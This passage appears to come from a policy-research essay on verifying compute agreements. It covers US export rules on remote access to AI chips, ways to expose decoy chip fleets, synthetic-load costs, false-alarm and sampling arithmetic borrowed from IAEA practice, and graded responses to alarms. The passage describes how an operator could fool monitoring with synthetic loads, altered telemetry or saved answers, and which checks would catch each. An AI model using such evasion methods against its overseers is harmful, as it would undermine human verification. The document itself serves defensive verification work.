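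In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of expecting to refuse them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires applicants to show that the buyer will check its customers rigorously and prevent unauthorised remote access. Applicants must also list remote users who are, or whose parent companies are, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. A verifier could later compare this list with the buyer's invoices. If the listed users never paid for anything, or never existed, the stated need for the chips was probably false.

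The remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, goes further because it covers data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

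A customer that rented 750 H100s full-time at the median price would pay about $1.8 million a month, so it should be easy to find in the accounts. The limit applies to linked data centres together, so the operator could not avoid it by spreading the chips across linked sites. But the limit covers the capacity that customers can use rather than the capacity they do use, so the resulting records would identify a customer without showing that it ran anything.

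Suppliers must obtain and keep information about how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone from the restricted countries owns or controls those customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the bureau will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. Suppliers therefore have a strong reason to insist on an answer. This helps with detecting decoys mainly because someone outside the data centre should have information about its customers, which a verifier could use to choose whom to contact.

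According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already installed can come under the rule if their use changes, and data centres that already serve the restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) notes that data centres don't need a licence for systems that only recommend products or content, but they have to report that they are using this exception. An operator could describe idle chips as a recommender system, but that would be a specific claim that a verifier could test.

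The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the transactions appear in monthly reports. According to National Law Review, these reports list the companies involved, their ultimate parents, any other end users, the destination, the product, its processing performance, the quantity and the date. A verifier could use them to work out how many chips should be at a site. The list doesn't include prices, hours sold or payments, so the reports would supply only *N* in the revenue calculation.

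The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau will accept comments until 19 January 2027 and that it once advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules. The bureau had previously supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend its powers to cover remote use. The House of Representatives passed that bill in January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (2026), but it had not become law when the rule came out. Nvidia says it is implementing the rule and supports a law that would give the rule explicit authority, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

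Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. With those two physical figures, the ministry could identify a site that had imported 10,000 H100s but used only enough electricity to keep them idle, even if it never saw the operator's accounts. It could also ask the tax authority, which presumably already receives the operator's revenue figures, whether customers had paid to use the chips.

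## What it takes to keep every record consistent

Malaysia's trade ministry would compare records from the customs office, the electricity company and the tax authority, none of which works for the data centre. An operator with a decoy fleet can easily falsify its own records. To match a record that someone else keeps, it has to supply what the record describes, such as a genuine chip or an actual payment, or persuade the record keeper to lie.

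| Record | Who produces it | Decoys it can expose | What a deceiver would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers in the registry | Manufacturer and owner | None by themselves | Matching labels |
| Signed reply to a location check | Chip | Replicas | A genuine chip at the site, or a chip's secret key |
| Unsigned telemetry | Chip, through the operator's software | Replicas and idle chips, if nobody alters the readings | Invented readings |
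| Signed telemetry | Chip | Replicas and idle chips | A synthetic load, or an altered sensor |
| Supply current at the chip | Verifier's probe | Replicas, idle chips and crude synthetic loads | A load that resembles the declared job, or a false reference recording |
| Site electricity | Utility | Replicas and idle chips declared as busy, if there are enough of them | Another use for the electricity, or help from the utility |
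| Heat removed by the cooling system | Verifier's sensors, or a water company | The same as site electricity | Another source of heat, or help from whoever takes the readings |
| Declared jobs | Operator; the verifier re-runs samples | All three, unless the declared job was itself pointless | Correct results that came from the site's own chips |
| Confirmation of a rental | Customer | All three, if the operator claims to have rented the chips out | A customer willing to lie |
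| Bank statements | Bank | All three, if the operator claims rent that nobody paid | Someone to make the payments |
| Accounts from staff and suppliers | People who built, ran or supplied the site | All three | Silence from everyone who knows |

A synthetic load made of real AI calculations can keep every physical record in the table consistent. The verifier then has to rely on re-running declared jobs and on information from customers and people who worked at the site.

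An operator that openly declares its chips idle has no inconsistency to hide, and the verifier can only ask why it bought them.

### Who would have to stay silent

Baker and colleagues list the employees who would know about different violations of an AI agreement. A false declaration would involve engineers who worked on the declared job, officials who ordered the deception and specialists who defeated the monitoring. A hidden data centre would also involve builders, maintenance and security staff, suppliers, and people in the finance, procurement and legal departments.

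An operator that uses a decoy as an alibi needs nearly all of these people to stay silent, because the real job ran at a hidden site. An operator that only wants to justify surplus chips needs far fewer accomplices, perhaps just those who schedule the jobs and those who keep the accounts.

If 50 people know about the scheme and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 64%. With 10 people, it is 18%. The 2% is invented, and it may be too high if the operator chose accomplices for their loyalty.

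To make reporting safer, Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant employees regularly visit a building the verifier controls. If every visit lasts equally long, the operator can't tell who talked. Rewards might also help, such as those from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. But rewards also give people a reason to invent accusations, so the verifier should pay only when other evidence confirms the claim.

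### The cost of tying up a working chip

In the earlier example of a site with 10,000 H100s, a busy chip draws about 1 kilowatt more than an idle one, including its share of the server and the cooling. Keeping it busy for a year takes an extra 8,760 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $700 at an assumed price of $0.08 per kilowatt-hour.

The lost rent is much larger, at about $20,800 a year if the operator could have rented the chip out 70% of the time at the median price of $3.39 an hour.

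| | One chip | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for a year of synthetic load | $700 | $7 million |
| Rent the operator gives up in a year | $20,800 | $208 million |
| Assumed purchase price, with a share of the server | $40,000 | $400 million |

(The rent and the purchase price are not separate losses to add together, because rent is how the operator would have earned back the price.)

Electricity costs about 3% as much as the lost rent. Even if electricity cost twice as much and rents were half as high, the figure would be only 13%. Forcing a cheat to run a synthetic load instead of leaving chips idle therefore adds little to the cheat's costs. Most of the cost comes from keeping a genuine chip at the declared site, which a verifier can require just by demanding signed replies.

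This assumes that the operator could have rented the chip out. If it couldn't, it gives up no rent and loses only the value the chip loses while idle. If we also assume that a chip loses a fifth of its price in a year, that loss is $8,000, still more than ten times the cost of the electricity. But an operator that plans to ship its chips elsewhere later might accept the loss as a storage cost.

### Cheaper loads and the checks they fail

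Cheaper loads exist, but each would work only against a verifier that had left out a particular check:

- Electric heaters save $40,000 for each chip they replace, but fail the first demand for a signed reply.
- Older or weaker chips can run real calculations, but lack the registered chips' keys.
- A very small program can keep GPU utilization at 100%, but not the finer counters or an independent power meter's reading.
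- Saved answers can pass re-execution, but leave the power record too low.
- Plain matrix multiplication uses about as much electricity as real training, so it saves only the effort of setting up a real job. A current probe with a reliable reference would very probably flag it.

An operator could also save money by running the synthetic load for only part of the year. If the verifier took readings only during one announced week, running the load for that week would cost about $13 per chip. But hourly readings from the utility would show that the site drew much less power in the other 51 weeks.

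### False alarms and independent checks

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 registered sites are decoys, and that a check detects 90% of decoys and wrongly flags 5% of honest sites. It will flag 9 decoys and about 50 honest sites, so only 15% of its alarms are true. The proportion is low because honest sites outnumber decoys by 99 to 1. In general, the share of true alarms is:

*p* × *d* / [*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

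Here *p* is the share of sites that are decoys, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. A second check can greatly increase the share of flagged sites that are decoys, but only if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Decoys flagged, of 10 | Honest sites flagged, of 990 | True alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check flags the site | 9.0 | 49.5 | 15% |
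| Two independent checks both flag it | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |
| At least one of two independent checks flags it | 9.9 | 96.5 | 9% |
| Two checks that use the same operator's software both flag it | 8.6 | 39.6 | 18% |

Requiring two independent checks to agree removes 95% of the false alarms but misses about one more decoy. The figures for checks that share software assume that the second check repeats 95% of the first check's correct alarms and 80% of its false ones. This is optimistic because it assumes the software reports accurately. If the operator has made the software report invented readings, both checks will pass the decoy, as will any others that use the same readings.

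Records from three outside organisations can also all look suspicious for the same innocent reason. An honest data centre with few customers will have a low electricity bill, little heat to remove and little revenue. The verifier would do better to look for contradictions between the records and what the operator declared. A lack of customers can't explain why a site declared to be in full use draws only as much power as an idle one.

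Nobody knows what share of sites are decoys. If it were 1 in 1,000 instead of 10 in 1,000, only 24% of alarms would be true, even with two independent checks. Repeating a check also adds false alarms. If a check with a 5% false-alarm rate runs every month and the results are independent, 46% of honest sites will trigger it at least once in a year.

Nuclear inspectors face the same problem and aim for fewer false alarms. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, sets its false alarm rate before it tests the accounts, generally at a small value such as 1%, according to the IAEA (2022) safeguards glossary. In the example of 1,000 sites, 48% of the alarms from one check with that rate would be true if it still detected 90% of decoys. But checks with stricter thresholds usually miss more decoys, so a verifier might not achieve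 both a 1% false alarm rate and 90% detection.

### How many chips to inspect

The sampling arithmetic for re-running jobs applies to chips as well. If a share *d* of the chips are decoys, an inspector who wants to find at least one with confidence *c* has to test *n* chips, where:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *d*)

Finding at least one decoy with 95% confidence requires testing 299 randomly chosen chips if 1% of the fleet are decoys, 59 if 5% are, and 9 if 30% are. An operator that wanted an alibi for a large training run would need thousands of decoys, so a small sample could expose it. The sample of 299 is for catching an operator that has replaced a small share of a large fleet.

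This rule slightly overstates the number for a small fleet, because an inspector who has tested a chip doesn't test it again. The IAEA's formula takes the size of the stock into account:

*n* = *N* × (1 − *β*^(1/*D*)), rounded up

*N* is the number of items, *D* is the number of defective ones, and *β* is the accepted chance of missing them all. For 1,000 chips with 10 decoys and a *β* of 5%, the required sample is 259 chips, compared with 299 under the simpler rule. The agency often accepts less certainty than 95%. Its usual low, medium and high levels are 20%, 50% and 90%, which require samples of 23, 69 and 230 chips under the simpler rule if 1% are decoys.

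Both formulas assume that the inspector chooses the chips at random and that the operator has no time to prepare. A week's notice may be too short for an operator to bring back thousands of missing servers, but it is long enough to put idle chips to work. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere, but it can carry out some inspections unannounced.

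At nuclear fuel factories, the agency combines short-notice visits on random dates with what it calls mailbox declarations. The factory sends its operating data to a secure electronic mailbox in near real time, before it knows whether an inspector will come. A chip operator could similarly declare its jobs each day. An inspector who arrived unexpectedly could then check whether the chips were running what the operator had declared.

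The agency may also inspect several sites at once, so that they can't lend each other material and have it counted twice. Signed replies make this less of a concern for chips, but inspectors who relied on labels would need the same precaution.

The last assumption is that the test is reliable. If it detects only half of the decoys it is used on, the inspector has to test 598 chips instead of 299. If it detects none, as when an inspector asks idle chips for signed replies, no sample is large enough. The test must also avoid flagging genuine chips. With a 1% false-alarm rate per chip, testing 299 chips at an honest site would produce at least one false alarm 95% of the time, so the inspector has to retest flagged chips with a better method.

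An inspector can also combine quick and slow tests. Some IAEA sampling plans divide the items between two or three methods and limit how many get the most precise measurement. A chip inspector could request a signed reply from all 299 chips, then examine recent jobs from a few dozen of them.

Inspections on this scale look feasible. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2024. If inspectors visited 1,000 chip sites three times a year and tested 299 chips each time at five minutes a chip, the testing would take about 75,000 hours a year, or full-time work for roughly 40 people, not counting travel.

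### When cheating stops paying

A verifier doesn't have to make deception impossible. Cankaya borrows the idea of a covert adversary from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A covert adversary is willing to cheat but wants to stay hidden, so the verifier can deter it if:

probability of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

Suppose a decoy fleet lets an operator divert chips worth $400 million. If the probability of detection is 90%, the penalty has to exceed $444 million to deter this, which is a little over two years' rent from 10,000 chips. If the probability is 20%, the penalty has to exceed $2 billion.

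Repeated checks help the verifier, because a single failed check can expose the decoy. If a monthly check had a 10% chance of exposing a decoy fleet, and each month's chance were independent, the fleet would be exposed within a year 72% of the time. A decoy fleet is more vulnerable to repeated checks than a hidden job that finishes in a few days, because its records have to stay consistent for as long as the operator needs the deception to last.

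But the months may not be independent. Cankaya points out that an attacker can build a copy of the verification system, practise on it in secret and use only the methods that work reliably. A method that defeats a check in January will probably defeat it in February too. Adding a different kind of check should therefore help more than repeating the same one, because the operator has to defeat all the checks at once.

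Deterrence also has limits that better detection can't remove. Cankaya assumes that even a cheating state wants to stay in the agreement. A state that is ready to leave has less reason to fear exposure, and one that expects a decisive military advantage may not be deterred by any penalty. The case for deterrence is more convincing for a cloud company, which could lose its chip supply and whose managers could go to prison.

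A more practical objection is that the verifier's staff may stop taking alarms seriously if 85% of them turn out to be mistakes, and a cheat can count on that. If staff investigate only one alarm in five, a check that detects 90% of decoys leads to an investigation of only 18% of them. The penalty needed to deter the $400 million diversion then rises from $444 million to $2.2 billion.

### What to do after an alarm

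The best answer to this objection seems to be a first response simple enough to use for every alarm, followed by more demanding steps for the few that remain unexplained. The IAEA's categories help with this. An implementation issue is anything that needs clarification or follow-up. A discrepancy is an inconsistency in a facility's records, or between those records and what the country reported or the inspectors observed. An anomaly is an unusual condition that might result from diversion or misuse, or another issue that prevents the agency from reaching a conclusion.

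None of these is a finding of guilt, because a discrepancy may have an innocent cause. The agency concludes that material may be missing only if nobody can explain the discrepancy. Kimpson recommends treating an alarm from a current monitor as this kind of anomaly, because the alarm shows only that the chip ran something unlike its declared work.

Combining these categories with the graded responses that Baker and colleagues propose, a verifier could proceed as follows:

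1. Ask the operator to explain the mismatch and to send supporting documents, such as a repair order.
2. Compare the explanation with a record from someone else, such as the company that did the repair.
3. If they disagree, inspect more chips, re-run more jobs and contact more customers at that site. The IAEA similarly draws up a new sampling plan when a sample contains defects.
4. If doubts remain, ask for access beyond the routine. The IAEA can request a special inspection when it considers a country's explanations inadequate, after consulting that country.
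5. Report the result to whoever can impose a penalty.

In the example with one check, the verifier starts with about 58 alarms, of which 9 are true. If the first two steps clear 80% of the honest sites and wrongly clear 10% of the decoys, 18 sites remain to inspect, and about 8 of them are decoys. If a closer inspection again detects 90% of decoys and wrongly flags 5% of honest sites, it flags about 8 sites, 94% of them correctly. These rates are invented, and the second set of checks has to be independent of the first.

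An operator could try to stall by refusing access or giving vague answers. The IAEA treats denied access, evidence of tampering with its equipment, and questions that remain unresolved after follow-up as possible anomalies in themselves. Under the US rule on remote access, a data centre that can't or won't supply enough information likewise creates a presumption against its supplier. Without such a rule, an operator with something to hide would do best to say as little as possible.

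Cankaya wants the procedure to end by attributing every alarm to either technical error or malice. Some cases will probably remain uncertain, so the parties should agree on a deadline and on what happens if a case is still unresolved by then. Baker and colleagues suggest a partial penalty for ambiguous findings, so that an operator can't get away with a large violation by splitting it into many ambiguous ones. Such a penalty could also punish an honest operator with poor records, so a verifier should probably reserve it for repeated cases.

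In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that an operator switch off some or all of its chips during an investigation. This makes sense if the chips may be running a forbidden job, but it would achieve little against a decoy, whose chips do nothing useful. A verifier that suspects a decoy should instead keep the site running, preserve the records and look for the site the decoy is meant to hide.

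### The burden on honest operators

Even an honest operator has reasons to resist these checks. A competitor could use telemetry and electricity readings to work out how much spare capacity the operator has. Customer confirmations reveal who the operator's customers are, and re-execution requires access to models and data. A chip maker that collects such readings also sells to the operator's rivals and may be setting the price of the operator's next order.

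Nuclear inspectors work under similar constraints. A country can ask the IAEA for managed access, which protects commercially sensitive information but must not prevent inspectors from doing necessary work. At certain uranium enrichment plants, inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, under arrangements that protect the details of the process.

For chips, Baker and colleagues propose automated tests that at first report only whether an operator complied, and release more only if an investigation requires it. Inspectors could also read the monitoring devices on site, under the operator's supervision, instead of sending the data elsewhere. This limited access should be enough for most decoy checks, because the verifier needs to know whether a declared job ran, not what the model learned.

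A cautious verifier can also wrongly suspect an honest operator. The verifier can estimate how many chip-hours the declared work needed by dividing the declared operations by the number an efficient chip could perform in an hour. If the verifier assumes that chips reach 50% of their peak rate and the operator's chips reach only 35%, the declared work accounts for just 70% of the chip-hours. The remaining 30% look like a decoy, although the operator is only less efficient. Baker and colleagues suggest using a rate that operators can achieve in practice and helping slower ones reach it, perhaps with compensation.

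At the 1% of hardware cost that Cankaya considers ideal, verification would cost $400 for a $40,000 chip, less than the electricity for a year of synthetic load. At the upper limit of 10%, it would cost $4,000, which is more than two months' rent and enough for a cloud company to notice. The cheapest checks use things that already exist, such as the chip's signing key, the utility's meter and the customer's copy of the invoice. A verifier could require these checks at every site and reserve current probes and re-execution for sites with unexplained alarms, or for agreements whose parties have reason to fear an alibi.

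Even the cheap checks would be relatively expensive for small operators, because writing declarations and answering questions takes staff time however few chips they own. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A similar limit would exempt most small companies, but the verifier would then have to watch for a large fleet registered under the names of many small companies.
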